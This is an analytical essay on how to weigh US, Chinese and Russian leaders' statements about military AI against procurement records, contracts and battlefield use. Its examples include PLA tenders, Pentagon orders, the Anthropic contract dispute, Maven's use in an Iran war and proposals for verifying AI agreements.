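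Russia adopted a national AI strategy in October 2019 but did not become a leader in the field. In November 2024 Jake Sullivan, the White House national security adviser, called the United States and China the leaders, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Russia would also struggle to pay for a race with either. Its economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, and sanctions bar most of its businesses from trading with the West, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

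Putin's prediction about drones was more useful, though only half right. Russia and Ukraine have both relied heavily on drones since 2022, but neither has surrendered despite losing enormous numbers of them.

### Xi's "intelligent military system"

At a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for the PLA to "gradually" build an intelligent military system. Politburo members run major party departments and some of the largest provinces. Xi also commands the PLA as chairman of the Central Military Commission, so his listeners would have understood a request from him as an instruction.

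The session took place two days before the PLA's 99th anniversary. Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, reports that Xi praised the PLA's "significant progress" and called for "decisive" advances. Xi described combat capability as the ultimate test of modernisation and asked for rigorous testing under combat conditions. He gave officers a standard to meet but attached no figures to it, so it would be hard to show that he or they had failed.

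The word "gradually" is slight evidence against a crash programme. A leader who mainly wanted to frighten Washington would probably have left it out.

Varma says that "unmanned technologies" broadly means AI tools. But the phrase is as loose as "intelligentization", and the PLA could do much of what Xi asked by buying drones that soldiers steer remotely.

Four months is too short to judge what followed. Xi first called for faster intelligentization in 2017, and the idea didn't spread through the National Defense University's main strategy textbook until 2020. But he returned to the subject at the 2022 congress and again in July 2026. A leader who raises a subject repeatedly over nine years with the people who control money and promotions probably wants something done about it. Putin's remark to schoolchildren provides no comparable evidence.

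### The case against a Chinese drive for general AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many Americans who want such a programme argue that China is already racing towards AGI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputed this in his June 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He found little evidence that China's leaders were directing an AGI effort, and argued that the story of a race benefited Western companies. He also warned that the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. But he acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector, according to the introduction to the English translation of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, the PLA Daily essay. The Wire China's *China isn’t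 racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) makes a shorter version of the case, and describes Chinese strategy as aiming at long-term development.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, reached a similar conclusion in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026). He found that Beijing seemed not to care about a race to AGI, although Chinese technology executives discussed AGI openly. Policy documents rarely mentioned AGI, and it did not appear in the official account of a Politburo study session on AI that Xi led in April 2025. Chan repeated the argument to a committee of the House of Representatives in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026).

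China's published targets support this view. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI by 2027 and 90% by 2030. If the government's main aim were to build AGI first, it would presumably care more about the most powerful models than about how many people and firms use ordinary ones.

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argued the opposite in October 2025, writing that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. The essay's translator objects that Johnson relied heavily on the ambiguous term and that much of his evidence fits general-purpose AI better.

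The Politburo used the term 通用人工智能 in April 2023. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, shows how later texts can help settle what it meant. The sceptic points out that party media usually clarify major announcements, and that a People's Daily article a couple of months later referred to the Politburo meeting and explained the term as systems that can do many tasks. The believer cites a February 2025 People's Daily article in which Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote that AI was in a "transitional phase" out of its weak form.

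The sceptic has better evidence about what the Politburo meant, because the earlier article explained that meeting. Gao was describing where the technology was heading, which a scientist could do even if the state had not adopted AGI as a goal.

### A general writes about AGI

The PLA Daily essay by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng avoids the problem of translation because it spells out the Chinese term once and then uses the English letters "AGI", which an editor's note defines as intelligence on a par with that of humans. The essay appeared on page 7 on 21 January 2025, in a long-running column about intelligentized warfare.

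Hu held the rank of major general, teaches at the National Defense University and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargame. Xi signed an order commending him.

Rong and Hu argue that AGI would speed up science as well as improve existing weapons. They fear that it could make attack so much easier than defence that striking first would be the best protection. Letting AGI fire weapons would hand decisions about human life to machines, but refusing to do so would make it less of a deterrent. Rong and Hu cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's doubts that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and insist that AI must stay under human control. They end by urging readers to learn to work with AGI and to guard against an enemy using it in a surprise attack.

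The translator concludes that it "seems wrong" to assume that the top of the Chinese system has not thought strategically about AGI, and that when Hu writes about AGI "it is not futurism". The first claim is reasonable if it means that an influential military teacher had thought about AGI, although the essay doesn't show that Xi had. The second is harder to accept, because much of the essay consists of open questions, such as whether a war without people is still a war, and many of its ideas come from Western writers. In an afterword, an editor warns that people who think they are 90% of the way to more general AI may have come barely 10%.

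Rong and Hu don't mention a Chinese programme, a budget or a deadline, and an army that only feared American AGI would also have reason to publish their essay. Later events also count against reading the essay as a sign of a new policy. The translator found no visible follow-up, and PLA writers moved on to practical matters such as buying equipment and using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

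### Newer evidence from Chinese companies

Several Chinese companies say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it "our destination". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, on a plan to give an AI "hands and feet" so that it can act in the world, observe the results and learn from them. The article argues that Western observers are wrong to treat DeepSeek as the only Chinese laboratory pursuing AGI.

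This weakens any claim that nobody in China is pursuing AGI, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Chan made a narrower claim about the state. Founders have their own reasons to announce grand goals, including attracting researchers and investors. The companies are also short of computing power. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much as Chinese ones.

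An open national drive would be easier to detect than a secret military project, because ministries, provinces and companies would need to know the goal, as they know the adoption targets. Suppose public policy would reveal an open drive 90% of the time and a secret project 15% of the time, and would falsely suggest a drive 5% of the time in a state with neither. These figures are invented to illustrate how much Ó hÉigeartaigh's blind spot matters. An analyst who gave each possibility, taken separately, a 30% chance and then found no sign of a drive would lower the estimate to about 4% for the open drive but only to 28% for the secret project.

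The chip shortage makes a very large secret project less likely than that second figure suggests, because the project would have to take computing power from companies that already complain of having too little. A small project would be much easier to hide.

The sceptical argument is persuasive, but analysts should also be careful about calling it a consensus, because a few people produced much of the evidence for it. Chan produced both the newsletter and the testimony to Congress. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-authored the research behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on how the story of a race spread.

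### American talk of a race

American leaders also talk about AI as a race, as in Hegseth's "Military AI Dominance" and Trump's "decisive and enduring AI advantage". Much of this language is aimed at other Americans. Transformer describes technology companies promoting the race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving "global dominance". Politicians who repeat such claims lose nothing if China turns out not to be racing, and may win support for budgets and looser rules.

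This language is poor evidence of a government programme to build AGI. The Review Commission could only advise Congress. In September 2025 The Wire China described the Trump administration as apparently more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor, and more interested in keeping American technology dominant worldwide. A Chinese analyst who cited the commission as proof of a state effort would make much the same mistake as an American who cited Hu. The strongest evidence of an American effort comes from companies, which are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope of matching human performance, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

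The talk of a race is better evidence that the American government wants to stay ahead of China, because officials have also acted on it. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Such rules can cost American companies sales, so a government that didn't care about its lead would have less reason to impose them. But the lost sales may be smaller than they seem. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy.

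American statements have become easier to misread because the Trump administration now prefers "super intelligence", or "SI", to "artificial intelligence". Bessent used the new term even for software involved in ordinary military decisions. Counting the phrase in official speeches would suggest a surge of interest in superhuman machines in autumn 2026, but much of the increase would only reflect the new name. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 causes a similar problem.

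### The nuclear statement of 2024

The White House said that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary included the same point, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Because both governments had put the commitment in writing, neither could later deny it without embarrassment.

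Even so, the commitment was easy to make. A year earlier, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quoted an expert who said that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. A leader who lets a machine decide whether to use them gives up personal power and risks an accidental war, so most leaders would want to keep that decision whatever their other plans. Sullivan said that neither side had feared the other was about to hand control to AI, and he called the principle a "good place to start".

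China's earlier reluctance makes its agreement somewhat more informative. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted a public declaration until then, while the United States had adopted a similar rule for itself in a memorandum the month before. If the declaration had meant nothing to Beijing, it could have agreed sooner. But China had also been resisting nuclear arms talks in general, so its reluctance may have had little to do with AI.

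The statement is most useful as a record of what both governments were willing to commit to. It did not provide for inspections or define "control". A president could satisfy it by personally ordering a launch, even if AI had detected the supposed attack, estimated its size and recommended the response.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The agreement on military AI that American officials described in November 2026 would go further, if it exists in that form. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day as a three-way summit with Putin. Accounts of what the leaders agreed differ widely.

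| Account | What it contains on AI |
|---|---|
| Xinhua's report, 19 November | Xi's call to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| Chinese foreign ministry's account | The same call, and Trump's wish to cooperate on "super intelligence", with no specific mechanism |
| Trump's remarks, 19 November | He and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good |
| Three-way declaration with Putin, 19 November | Nothing |
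| Bessent on CNBC, 20 November | An agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions |

No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. Xinhua was willing to report agreements, since its *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes one to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries. It had a particular reason to report one on AI, because Xi had been publicly asking for human control for months. Croucher (2026) complained in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the joint declaration with Putin covered nuclear war, the United Nations, fuel and officials' immunity. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*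 (Udinmwen, 2026).

Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement. Read literally, the first version might rule out a missile defence system that fires by itself, which American policy allows and some PLA researchers have proposed. The last would permit almost any autonomous weapon if a person had ordered the operation. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from the agreement about which weapons the two countries will build.

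Bessent was speaking on a business channel, and he runs the Treasury rather than the armed forces. He presented the agreement as a major achievement of a trip that, according to Reuters, had produced few tangible victories. This gave him a motive to make a general exchange about guardrails sound like a firmer agreement.

An earlier White House claim also gives reason for caution. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that after Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Eight weeks later, Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's own remarks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found that the foreign ministry's account included "super intelligence" but attributed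 the phrase to Trump. Xi may have agreed only to let Trump use it. Both governments did announce one result of the September meeting, a channel for handling incidents that involve AI, so that claim deserves more confidence.

The Chinese account is not neutral either. Xi's call for human control suits China, which has less computing power than the United States, because international limits could slow the leading country more than its rivals. The United States is ahead, so Trump's opposition to global rules fits its interests too. Since each leader took the position his country's interests would predict, neither revealed much about how he would behave if those interests changed.

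"Human control" can also mean less to Chinese officials than Americans might assume, because China's narrow definition of an autonomous weapon excludes anything that people can still stop. A drone swarm that chooses its own targets but has an off switch could count as under human control. In 2023, 164 countries, including the United States, voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, while Russia voted against it and China abstained, Breaking Defense reported.

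Most likely, Trump and Xi agreed on something vague and Bessent made it sound more precise. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments then published the same sentence about military decisions, that would be much better evidence of an agreement than Bessent's interview, but without some way to check compliance, either government could still publish it without intending to follow it.

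### When subordinates repeat the leader

Personal rule makes a leader's orders more informative. A leader who can dismiss generals and redirect budgets is more likely to get what they want than one who can be blocked by a parliament, a court or a rival party. Xi's remark to the Politburo is therefore better evidence of what the PLA will try to do than a similar remark from the prime minister of a fragile coalition would be of that country's plans.

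The same power makes a leader's promises less believable, because nobody in China could easily punish Xi for quietly relaxing human control over weapons. An American president faces more resistance, from Congress and the press, but Trump rescinded Biden's rules on military AI with little difficulty.

Once a powerful leader has spoken, subordinates have a strong motive to repeat the leader's words whether or not they agree. When Serdyukov promised Putin work on "genetic" weapons in 2012, he was repeating Putin's own list. The many promises in PLA Daily that commanders will keep the final decision are similarly hard to count as separate opinions.

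This happens in Washington too. Bessent had publicly differed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but in the interview about Shenzhen he played down the disagreement and said officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". Outsiders could learn more about the debate inside the government from the earlier disagreement than from the later show of unity. Bessent's use of "SI" mostly shows which term the president likes.

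Subordinates are more informative when they say something the leader has not. Hu's essay deserves attention partly because Xi had not made AGI a slogan, so Hu was probably not just echoing him. Subordinates can also add information by explaining a leader's phrase, as People's Daily did after the 2023 Politburo meeting, or by attaching a task and a deadline to it. An analyst could therefore set aside every sentence that copies the leader and study the rest.

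Fear of a leader can also distort the information the leader receives. When Xi told the Politburo that the PLA had made "significant progress", he was relying on reports from officers who had watched him remove most of the Central Military Commission and had good reason to send him encouraging news. His speech is therefore stronger evidence of his goals for the PLA than of its current capabilities.

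## Checking words against budgets, contracts and use

Armed forces can rarely buy, install and practise with AI without leaving evidence, so analysts can compare what leaders and officers say with what their governments do next. The comparison works best for ordinary, legal projects. It can show that a state has begun work on something it talked about, but rarely how far the work has got.

### The three-way test

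The analyst starts by picking out a claim that could prove false, such as "Our navy will use AI to find submarines." A navy that meant this would have to buy software, collect recordings of underwater sound and train crews. A claim like "AI will decide future wars" is useless for this purpose because no purchase or exercise would contradict it.

Next, before looking at the evidence, the analyst writes down what should follow from the claim and by when. For the submarine claim, that might be tenders (public invitations for companies to bid) within two years, contracts a few months later, and software on some ships within five years. Large armed forces buy so many things that an analyst who decides afterwards what counts will nearly always find a match.

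The analyst then looks for the evidence and sorts the result.

| Result | Example | Likeliest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Said and done | The navy announces the software, and crews train with it | Treating a tender or a demonstration as a working system |
| Said and not done | Five years pass and the ships still lack it | Assuming the navy gave up, when the work is late or secret |
| Done and not said | The software is on the ships, but no public text mentioned it | Never finding out |

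If the deadline has not passed, or the evidence would be secret anyway, the honest answer is that nobody outside knows yet.

Evidence that a state has acted can also show different things. A tender shows only that an office had permission to ask for something. A contract shows that the government has promised money. An exercise shows that soldiers have tried the system, and use in war shows that commanders were willing to depend on it. It is easy to make the mistake of writing that an army "has" a technology after seeing only the tender.

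### What the PLA asked companies to build

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024 to attract bids from Chinese companies, especially ones that had not worked for it before. The three CSET researchers used keywords and a language model to find the documents, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies.

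The figure of 9,000 includes anything that might involve AI, such as data collection or hardware that could run AI software. It counts both early notices of intent and formal tenders, so one project may appear more than once.

Many of the requests match what Chinese officers write about. Officers want faster kill chains, and the PLA asked for software to find, identify and track targets on land, at sea and in space. They write about influencing what enemies believe, and the PLA asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of material in at least ten languages. They also write about swarms, and the PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away.

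The requests also support one of the Chinese officers' complaints, that they have too little data on underwater warfare. The PLA asked for projects to map the seabed and to measure background noise, salinity and temperature, which help sonar operators detect submarines. Trying to buy such data is better evidence of a shortage than a complaint in a research paper.

The requests match the statements less closely in other places. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding and tracking, and a few concerned assessing damage after a strike. Officers have also described systems that would assign a weapon to each target, and some would let AI command missile defences. None of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe would give a machine that much authority. The prediction that unmanned systems will do most of the fighting is harder to check against this study, which mostly leaves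 those systems out.

Some of the PLA's requests fit badly with the Chinese government's public statements. The government says it "always advocates the peaceful use of outer space", but the PLA asked for tools to track satellites precisely and interfere with their signals. The researchers note that the Chinese word for "target" (目标) can also mean any object a sensor detects, so some of the requests may have been for ordinary surveillance.

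They conclude that Beijing is "backing up its words with concrete steps". That seems true of experiments. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many called for results within three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying many ideas and expected some to fail. But the requests were so varied that almost any idea in PLA Daily would match one, so a single match is weak evidence of a priority. The researchers did not count requests by task because many were vague or covered several tasks.

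A larger second order would be better evidence. A six-month trial that began in 2024 should by now have led to a larger order or ended without one, so repeating the search on requests from 2025 and 2026 would show which experiments the PLA thought worth continuing.

The requests are weaker evidence of motives. The researchers may be right that the PLA wants AI to make up for weak officers, but an army with excellent officers could ask for the same software.

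### Generative AI in Chinese military intelligence

In August 2024, PLA Daily published an article arguing that large AI models could write intelligence briefs and predict changes on the battlefield, but could not replace fresh intelligence. If the PLA took this seriously, it would likely have started buying such models for its intelligence staff.

Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, looked for those purchases. She found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the procurement records of the PLA and China's defence industry, mostly from late 2023 onwards. But she identified only three likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence work. Another fifteen were plausible, but the documents were too vague to confirm them.

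Even the three likely cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. One was a system to detect disease outbreaks from online data, which is closer to public health than to battlefield intelligence. Another came from an institute of a state-owned shipbuilder. The third was an April 2025 request to collect and analyse material from news sites and social media, and Haver could not tell whether the PLA or a defence company had made it. By mid-2025 there was good evidence of interest but little public evidence of purchases by the PLA's own intelligence staff.

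Other evidence in the report points to more activity. PLA institutes had applied for patents on using language models to summarise foreign websites and process satellite images. References to DeepSeek appeared in procurement records in February 2025, a month after the company released R1. By late May there were more than 150, though some came from the same documents. One contractor, TRS, said customers for its intelligence model included the PLA's National Defense University. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work.

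The two studies are not fully independent. Probasco and colleagues quote a request for a disease-warning system in almost the same words as Haver, so both probably found the same tender. Haver also found the published result, which ranked a Beijing company first among the bidders.

### What public tenders leave out

Public tenders exclude classified work. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons among their 9,000 documents. Yet at the parade in September 2025 the PLA displayed combat aircraft designed to fly themselves alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The PLA must buy such aircraft through other channels. The absence of a public tender for an autonomous weapon is therefore almost no evidence that a military isn't seeking one.

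Tenders also don't show whether the PLA awarded a contract. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* describes an earlier CSET study of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. Dividing these awards by the 9,000 requests wouldn't give a reliable success rate, because one project can produce several requests and the PLA may not publish every award. A contract also doesn't show that the product worked.

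The quotations from the tenders are also hard for other researchers to check. The documents are no longer online, and the CSET researchers did not cite individual tenders because they are sensitive, though the researchers invite questions about them.

Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces, because they lack systematic and reliable information. The same caution applies to both studies. They support the claim that the PLA is paying for experiments with AI across many kinds of operation, but not a claim such as "a third of Chinese brigades use AI for targeting". Any report that gives a figure like that should explain where it came from.

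Nouwens suggests watching civilian decision-making software in China as a proxy for the PLA's likely progress towards AI-enabled command. This could show what the PLA would be able to build, but not whether its officers had adopted it, because Chinese hospitals or power companies might use such software for years before generals trusted it.

### Which of the January orders the Pentagon carried out

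Hegseth's orders of January 2026 are easier to test because many had dates. By early December the public record was still patchy.

| Order | Due | Public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give three million staff leading AI models, at all classification levels | No fixed date | ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on 31 August, for unclassified work | Partly done |
| Put "any lawful use" in every AI contract | 8 July | The Pentagon dropped Anthropic for refusing similar terms | Enforced at least once, overall compliance unknown |
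| Set benchmarks for the objectivity of models | 9 April | Contract templates on "truth-seeking" AI, dated 20 October | Something similar, six months late |
| Write plans for hiring AI staff | 10 March | A June recruitment drive for a "War Force" | Recruitment under way, plans not public |
| Experiment with AI agents for managing battles | First demonstration by July | A targeting tool that uses AI agents, reported in June | Possibly done |

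GenAI.mil, the platform for ordinary staff, is the clearest success, but it was slow to add models. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join Gemini there. ChatGPT and Grok took almost nine months (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The delay suggests that the Pentagon's rule about getting new models within 30 days of release was ambitious, but it doesn't prove that the Pentagon broke the rule, which Holland & Knight describe as a criterion for future purchases.

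Access to AI tools is also a poor measure of their usefulness. In July a Pentagon team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents. Two months later an anonymous official complained to a reporter, "I can't build agents", and said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official may not be typical, but a count of GenAI.mil accounts would not have shown the problem.

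Some of the matches may be coincidences. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the templates on "truth-seeking" AI implement a 2025 executive order, so the Pentagon might have issued them without Hegseth's memo. The targeting tool reported in June in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) fits the Agent Network project well, but it may have come from another programme. The "War Force", which *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) describes as young recruits on two-year terms, fits the order on hiring but does not show that each part of the department had written its plan.

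American evidence is also becoming scarcer. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website. The new site no longer sets out the office's priorities and structure, and names only its two most senior officials, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven, the office's best-known programme. These gaps will make the next round of checks harder, but they are weak evidence that the Pentagon is hiding anything in particular, because offices often trim their websites during a reorganisation.

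### The dispute over "any lawful use"

SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) traces the dispute with Anthropic to autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with wording that allowed all lawful uses. Hegseth's January memo then made this demand a rule for all suppliers.

The court record connects Hegseth's January order to his dispute with Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises an appeals court opinion in which the judges described the order and then his 24 February meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth gave the company three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term, and it refused. In an earlier court order, reproduced on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges called this refusal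 the "impetus" for labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. These facts are better evidence than a press release because both sides could contest them before the judges.

The Pentagon then largely did what it had said it would do. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The department seems to have narrowly missed its deadline.

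Judges have disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted legally. In August a district judge called its move against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", but in September an appeals court upheld the exclusion under a different law, by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing and that the case was still open in November. Under the three-way test, the contract order counts as "said and done", at least for this supplier, because the Pentagon took on the work of replacing a model it was already using in classified systems.

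### Maven and the war with Iran

The war with Iran provides the strongest evidence that the American armed forces use AI in combat as well as write strategies about it. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through the Maven Smart System. Maven, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders follow and direct a battle. Relying on a system in war suggests more confidence in it than attending a demonstration does, because lives are at risk if it fails.

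A public order can be sincere and still take a long time to change what soldiers use. The war began on 28 February, the day after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. An analyst who took his announcement literally would have been wrong about which model American forces were using then. By September, according to Michael, Maven had been running on other companies' models for months.

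Official statements about human control are much harder to check. The American military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The claim about final decisions is probably literally true, because Maven helps people choose targets and does not fire missiles itself. But an army would say the same thing whether its officers examined every target carefully or approved whatever the software suggested.

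The speed of the campaign doesn't show how carefully people checked the targets, because that also depends on how many teams were approving them. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. A single team approving them all could hardly have checked anything, but 30 teams working in parallel would have had about 43 minutes for each target.

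Newsweek also reported that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Even if an officer made the final decision to attack, they may have had bad information and little time to question it.

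To test the claim about human decisions, outsiders would need to know how long officers spent on each suggested target, what evidence they saw, and how often they rejected the software's advice. If officers rejected almost nothing, either the software was very good or the review was very weak. To help determine which, investigators could compare the approved targets with what the strikes hit.

### Work that nobody announces

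The test needs a claim to check, so it cannot be used when a government says nothing. This gap is tolerable for ordinary military work. Armies keep many legal projects secret, but a rival that misses some of them can still prepare for the general threat.

The gap matters much more for work that an agreement forbids and that a government has strong reason to hide. The same government may publish accurate accounts of its legal projects, which will make it look honest. Suppose a state has 20 military AI programmes and announces 15. An analyst who traces all 15 to contracts and units could report that the state's statements are completely reliable while knowing nothing about the other five, which may be secret because they break an agreement.

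Reading more documents would not solve this. A forbidden AI programme would be more likely to come to light through an accident or a defector, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did, or through inspectors finding chips that a government could not account for.

### Statements under an AI agreement

Published statements could still be useful if states agreed to limit some military uses of AI. For example, each government could declare its relevant programmes, sites and rules, and inspectors could compare the declaration with what the government had already published. An American declaration that left out Maven would obviously be incomplete, as would a Chinese one that left out the drone swarms shown flying on state television. A government could still hide a programme it had never mentioned, but would find it awkward to leave out one that its own officers had praised.

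Statements could also give inspectors grounds for questions, as Iranian remarks about nuclear weapons did for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors would do best to name a document and ask for something they could check. For example, they might ask which unit received the system for controlling 80 aircraft, and whether the system can choose targets. They might also ask the Pentagon whether it has updated Directive 3000.09 and, if so, ask to see the new text.

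If an agreement punished governments for frank statements, they would soon make fewer of them. The PLA could stop publishing essays about autonomous weapons if every one led to an accusation, and the Pentagon could move more of its orders into classified annexes. It would be wiser to make questions routine and to require both sides to publish the same basic information, such as their rules on autonomous weapons. Otherwise the United States, which publishes more of its binding rules, would face more questions about them than China and might reasonably object.

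Inspectors would also need a way to test the answers, because a government could reply to every question promptly and in detail and still be lying. The right to visit a few sites, examine computer logs or count chips would make a false answer risky, even if inspectors used it only occasionally.
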